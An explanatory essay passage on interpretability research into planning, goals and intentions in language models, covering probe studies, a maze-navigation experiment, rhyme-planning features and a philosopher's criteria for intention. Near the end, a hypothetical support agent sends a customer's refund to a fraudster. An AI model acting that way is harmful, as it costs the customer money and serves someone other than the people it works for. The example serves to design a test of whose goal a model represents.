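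Kortukov and colleagues trained probes on activations from the end of each sentence of reasoning to predict how often the model would later show a behaviour. The probes correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64–91% of cases. Probes trained to recognise the behaviour in finished answers were much worse at predicting it, so a model's activations seem to hold separate information about what it is likely to do.

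Kortukov and colleagues say that this information intuitively captures the model's intentions. It might capture something simpler, such as how harmful a request looks, which would also help to predict a refusal. They also used the probes to control behaviour, by generating several candidate sentences and keeping the one with the most favourable prediction. This method selects among texts without changing the activations, so its success shows that the predictions are useful, but not that the activations they are based on cause the behaviour.

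### A model in a maze

The earliest evidence of planning inside neural networks came from programs that play games. A network trained only to predict moves in Othello represented the state of the board, and this representation affected its moves. Later studies found signs of planning in other game-playing networks, including one that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. Games are convenient for this work because everyone agrees on what counts as winning, and a network that outputs only moves can't be imitating the way people talk about plans.

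*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, applies similar methods to a language model. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had to move through a grid of walls and open squares to a goal. It received the whole grid as text, reasoned briefly and chose one of four directions. The main test used 300 grids, with ten runs on each at temperature 0.7.

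The model made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. One would expect this from a model heading for the goal, but not from one with a habit such as trying "right" first.

In another test, the model had to fetch a key to get through a locked door, and it reached the goal in 100% of runs. The researchers then removed the door but left the key, and the model still picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. Of its moves off the shortest route, 75% were towards the key. The researchers suggest that the model associates keys with progress because of the games it read about in training. A habit of collecting keys would also have helped when the door was there, so the perfect score in that test is slightly less impressive.

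The researchers trained probes on the model's activations from just before and just after its reasoning. One kind of probe reconstructed the grid square by square, and the other predicted the moves the model would make.

| What the probe had to get right | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contents of a square | 75% | 60% | 20% |
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
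| The next five moves in order | 7.3% | Below 7.3% | 0.1% |

Before reasoning, the activations contained some information about the route and an imprecise map that, on average, placed the agent and the goal within two steps of their real positions. After reasoning, the map was harder to read from the activations, the next move was easier to predict, and the later part of the route was harder to predict. The probes had to predict moves from sampled runs, so if different lines of reasoning could lead to different moves, even a perfect probe applied before the reasoning would have made mistakes.

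Once the model had finished reasoning, the probability of its chosen action token was close to 1, so the researchers measured its uncertainty by counting how often it chose each move over repeated runs. Even at temperature 0.7, sampling that token would almost always give the same move as greedy decoding, so the variation between runs must have arisen earlier, while the model was writing its reasoning. Making only the choice of action token deterministic would change almost nothing, whereas greedy decoding throughout would limit the model to a single line of reasoning on each grid.

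Someone who walks into a dead end because they misremember the way is still trying to get home, and the maps also let the researchers check whether the model's mistakes were of this kind. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the map extracted from the model with the probe. The researchers conclude that many failures came from a poor map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

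This is a good idea, but some of the agreement may be due to chance. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lie on a shortest route, so an inaccurate map will make many wrong moves look right. This happens less often in a maze with only one route. Agreement was 88.4% on the grids with the fewest walls among those that produced any mistakes, and 37.4% in mazes. Overall, the model's moves also fitted the real grid better than the decoded maps, which suggests that the probe missed some of the model's information about the grid.

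Finally, the researchers tested whether the model's activations cause its choice of move. They moved the agent or the goal, recorded the activations for the altered grid, and copied them into a run on the original one. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts, while copying every layer always did. But copying every layer is close to showing the model a different grid, so the second result is little evidence of how the model uses its map. The probes show that the model has information about the goal and the route, but nobody has yet shown that the states they read guide its moves.

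### Choosing the rhyme first

The causal evidence is better for rhyming. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Under greedy decoding, the model continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have selected the rhyming word only on reaching the end of the line, or it might have selected it before starting the line.

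The researchers broke the activations into *features*, patterns that each respond to something recognisable, such as a particular word. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a line that led up to "habit". When they added the "green" feature while the model was writing a poem about moonlight, the second line changed from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Over 25 poems, the model ended the line with the word whose feature they had added in 70% of cases.

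In the carrot poem, the change worked only at the line break, where the features were naturally active. This makes it unlikely that the researchers had simply forced a word on the model. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not have planned ahead in the other poems, or the researchers' tools may have missed the plans.

Hanna and Ameisen based a definition of planning on this kind of result. Under it, a model plans if an internal state representing a later word causes the model to write both that word and earlier text that leads up to it. Given "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin" and later write it. It would then meet the first condition but probably not the second, because the next word is "is" whatever the capital may be.

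Their simplest test was whether a model chose correctly between "a" and "an". After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first. Of the five Qwen-3 models they tested, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably wrote "an", while the smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for "accountant" and similar words made correct uses of "an" less likely. When a model had failed to write "an" where it was needed, making those features five times as strong made "an" much more likely, and strengthening random features didn't.

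The example also shows how a random draw can override a plan. If the sampler picks "a" instead of "an", the model has to continue with something like "bookkeeper". The active feature for "accountant" helped determine the probabilities, but it couldn't guarantee the next word.

On rhyming couplets, the Qwen models met only half of the definition. Changing the features for a rhyme at the end of the first line often made the larger models end the second line with the new sound. But the words in between didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original words did. The models seemed to carry the sound forward and find a word for it near the end of the line. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that planning in models of this size is rudimentary but improves with scale. *What's the plan?* used simpler methods on a range of models and also found that steering could change a rhyme or the answer to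 a question.

More recently, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method that makes plans easier to read by translating activations into ordinary sentences. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*, the method's output for a couplet shows Claude Opus 4.6 planning to end it with "rabbit". Opus 4.6 is far more capable than Haiku 3.5 or the small Qwen models, so this suggests that planning rhymes isn't limited to weak models. But these sentences are only interpretations of the activations, and showing that the model relies on the plan they describe still requires the same kind of intervention.

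### Does a plan amount to an intention?

Iwan Williams, a philosopher at the University of Copenhagen, has examined how closely planning to write "rabbit" resembles intending to write it. In an interview on the AITEC Philosophy Podcast, titled *Iwan Williams*, he describes five properties that philosophers associate with intentions and assesses how well current models satisfy each.

| Property | What it requires | Williams's verdict |
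|---|---|---|
| Directive function | The state works to bring something about, where a belief only records how things are | Some evidence, with complications |
| Distality | It can concern the distant future as well as the next moment | Fairly strong |
| Abstraction | It can leave the details open, like an intention to find a well-paid job | Fairly strong |
| Commitment | It settles on one option, and stays settled without a good reason to reconsider | Weakest |
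| Planning | It leads to further steps towards its end and rules out plans that conflict with it | Fairly strong |

Williams applies these tests to the features for planned rhymes and to *function vectors*, internal states that stand for a task. If a prompt lists "rich, poor, young, old, big, small" and then gives "up", a model will answer "down". When researchers extracted the state responsible and added it while a model was reading only the word "common", the model answered "rare". The state seems to work as an instruction to give the opposite of whatever word the model is given.

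Whether an internal state has a directive function may depend on how it arose. On one common account, a heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood is why hearts evolved. A model trained only to predict other people's text never had to write its own during training, so a state that directs its writing may be a by-product of learning to predict. This worry is weaker for models also trained with reinforcement learning on their own answers.

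On commitment, Williams points out that the features for "rabbit" and "habit" are active together and both influence the line. By contrast, someone who intends to have lunch with a friend doesn't also intend to be on a plane at that time, though they may want both. He adds that the model samples its last word from a distribution, so it might end with "rabbit" in seven runs out of ten and another word in the rest.

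The first of these points is much stronger than the second. If sampling kept the model from committing to a word, greedy decoding would make it commit. Anthropic's researchers used greedy decoding for the carrot poem, so the model would have written "rabbit" every time, barring rounding differences. Yet the feature for "habit" was still active at the line break, so the model's output was predictable even though it had not ruled out the alternative. Sampling only makes the competition between the two words visible in the output. Williams himself suspects that the problem goes deeper than sampling, because these networks always have many features active at once.

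The model might also commit to a rhyme only after the line break, for example once the line reads "His hunger was like a starving" and "habit" hardly makes sense. In the maze, the model's reasoning left one move with a probability close to 1, which looks like settling on an option. Sticking to a plan across moves was harder there, because the prompt asked for one move at a time from the current grid and included no record of an earlier plan. The model had to work out its route again at every step. An agent that keeps its written plan in its context has something more stable to return to.

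In the abstract of his paper, listed on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams*, Williams concludes that models have states that resemble human intentions in many respects but differ in important ways. He thinks there may be no clear yes or no answer to whether these states are intentions. Friedman and Duede describe a stricter procedure, which lists the features of beliefs, desires and intentions and classifies an internal state only if it fits exactly one of the lists. If commitment is on the list for intentions, the "rabbit" feature doesn't qualify as one, even though it does much of what an intention does. Williams's graded answer seems more useful, because it lets us identify which part of an intention is missing.

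### Whose goal does the model represent?

Finding a goal represented inside a system doesn't show that the system has that goal. To predict what happens next in a detective story, a model has to keep track of what the murderer wants. Hanna and Ameisen found that the features involved in planning weren't specific to planning and seemed simply to represent the planned word. A feature for "accountant" can presumably be active because the model is about to write the word or because it has just read it. The probes in the maze found the goal square partly because the prompt marked it with a G, so their success doesn't show that the model was trying to get there.

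Chai and Railton (2025) note in *Agency in Humans and AI* that people still set most of the goals of AI agents, as a passenger does for a driverless taxi, and leave the agents to work out the steps. Humans and other animals can revise their ultimate ends. This is a real difference in autonomy, but a goal that began with someone else can still be the agent's own, as with the sheepdog bred for herding.

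People can often recognise their own goals. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* tests a small part of this ability in models by adding the activations for a known concept to a model and asking about its internal state. In some circumstances, models noticed the addition and named the concept correctly. They could also, to some extent, recall earlier internal states and tell them apart from the text they had read. Reporting an inserted concept falls far short of recognising a goal as one's own, but a system could have goals without being able to report them, as a cat does.

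Researchers can better test whose goal a model represents by checking how the representation affects what the model does. Suppose the support agent reads a message from a fraudster who wants a customer's refund sent to a different account. The agent has to represent the fraudster's goal to recognise the fraud, so a probe may well find it. Researchers could then weaken that representation. If the agent had been blocking the payment and now lets it through, it was tracking someone else's goal. If it had been sending the money to the fraudster and now stops, the goal was guiding its own actions.

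This test can't distinguish the model's own goals from those of a character it is playing, because either would guide what the model writes. To tell them apart, researchers would have to change the character and see whether the same internal state still directs the model's actions.
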